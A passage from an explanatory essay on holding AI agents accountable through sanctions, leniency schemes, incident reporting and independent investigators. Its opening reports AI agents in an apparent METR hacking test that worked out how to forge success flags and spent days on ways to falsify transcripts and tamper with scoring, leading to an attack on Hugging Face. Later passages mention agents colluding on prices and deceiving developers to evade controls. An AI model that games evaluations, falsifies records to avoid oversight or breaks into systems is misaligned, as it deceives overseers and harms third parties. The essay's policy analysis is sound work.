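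The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how the prospect of a penalty can deter a simple cheat but encourage more dangerous ones. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the codes, called flags, that proved success in their hacking test. METR believes that they could have submitted these and passed. They held back because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. In response to the expected check, the agents spent days on ways to falsify transcripts and tamper with the scoring, and the attack grew out of that work.

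Sanctions on agents are also easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling an agent's tools, excluding it from valuable transactions or banning it permanently, but they acknowledge that a developer could change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. A sanction therefore works better if it still applies to the principal when they switch agents. A marketplace could also require a deposit for each new agent, so that replacing agents repeatedly becomes expensive.

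Criminal liability usually depends on a person's state of mind. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, a program that escaped Robert Morris's control in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Morris was convicted even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have sent the agents to Hugging Face. Civil liability for negligence would fit such a case better, because it does not require anyone to have intended the break-in.

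### Leniency for those who confess

Competition authorities raise the chance of detection by rewarding cartel members that confess. Under US policy, the first firm to confess avoids criminal prosecution. MAN revealed the European trucks cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion in 2016, with reductions for those that cooperated, as Idowu and colleagues report.

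Leniency works by giving cartel members a reason to distrust one another. Suppose two firms each expect to earn 3 million from continued collusion, with a 10% chance of a 10 million fine. If both stay silent, each can expect 3 − 1 = 2 million. If only one confesses, it gets nothing and the other pays 10 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so the expected fine is 5 million. When a firm thinks its partner will confess with probability q, its expected results are

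silence: 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q

confession: −5q

Confessing is the better choice once q exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). If the authority has a 25% chance of discovering the cartel without help, the threshold falls to about 9%. Leniency therefore depends on a real risk of discovery, and it helps most where authorities already investigate effectively.

Evidence from actual cartels is encouraging but indirect, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that US cartel discoveries rose when the current leniency policy began, then fell below their level before the policy. We would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

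Idowu and colleagues propose extending the idea to agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and agents that did so later would get less leniency. Platforms could also pay bounties to agents that report others. The paper also describes a proposal by Banerjee (2023) in which a platform guarantees the revenue of the first pricing agent to undercut its partners, but only if the partners retaliate by cutting their own prices. In theory, the guarantee makes all the agents return to competitive prices, and the platform never has to pay.

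The paper is conceptual and does not test these schemes together. It also lists serious difficulties, including that agents might file false reports about rivals or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Agents that have learned to keep prices high may have nothing like knowledge of a conspiracy, and so nothing to confess. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, which would undermine the race to be first.

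Leniency for principals looks more promising. A company that finds signs of collusion in its agent's log understands the value of immunity. It can also supply records that others can check, and may be the only party able to do so. The same offer should extend to employees, whom EU law already protects from retaliation when they report certain breaches.

### Incident reports and independent investigators

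Reporting duties aim to bring evidence out before anyone asks for it. Existing duties depend mainly on the type of harm.

| Rule | What organisations must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Personal data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days, once the postponed rules apply |
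| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

*Main duties relevant to AI agents. The California law took effect in January 2026.*

A lie that one company's agent told another's about a meeting would probably fall outside all four. So would most collusion, unless it caused one of the listed harms. These reports also go mainly to authorities, although EU data protection law requires organisations to tell people directly when a breach puts them at high risk. The person best able to recognise a false statement or a stalker may therefore never hear about the incident.

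*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that organisations whose agents share an environment report incidents to one another and agree in advance on a joint response. Otherwise, each may have to discover the same problem separately. A report could give only the time, the agent's identity and the messages affected, without sharing the full logs.

METR's investigators needed OpenAI's invitation, and some critics want AI investigators to have powers like those of aviation investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after an accident. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to help establish the facts, but the board reaches its own conclusions. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

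Pilots, too, can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA. A similar arrangement for AI would suit accidents such as a badly configured test, but not the use of agents to stalk someone. A safety investigator who found evidence of such stalking would need a way to refer the case to the police.

An AI investigation board would need computing power, access to the models as well as their logs, and authority over companies in several countries. Aviation has international rules for sharing investigations between the countries involved, but aviation accidents are far rarer than agent failures. An AI board would therefore have to concentrate on the most serious cases and leave ordinary disputes to arbitrators and courts.

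### When a penalty comes too late

A fine cannot make a disclosed address secret again, though it can compensate a firm for a bad contract. Deterrence is also weakest where the harm is greatest. An operator with only $200,000 and a 10% chance of losing it all faces an expected loss of $20,000, even if its agent could do $10 million of damage. A stalker may not care about the penalty.

This is a strong argument against relying on sanctions for irreversible harm. Irreversible actions need checks beforehand, such as a person's approval before an agent discloses an address or a waiting period before it makes a large payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends both, but notes that they make agents slower and harder to use at scale. They are easiest to justify for the few actions that nobody can undo. Even then, a person may approve a harmful request that looks ordinary, such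 as an invitation from a mutual acquaintance.

An investigation can protect the next victim before anyone is found responsible. Hugging Face closed the agents' entry routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials before it knew whose agents had attacked it.
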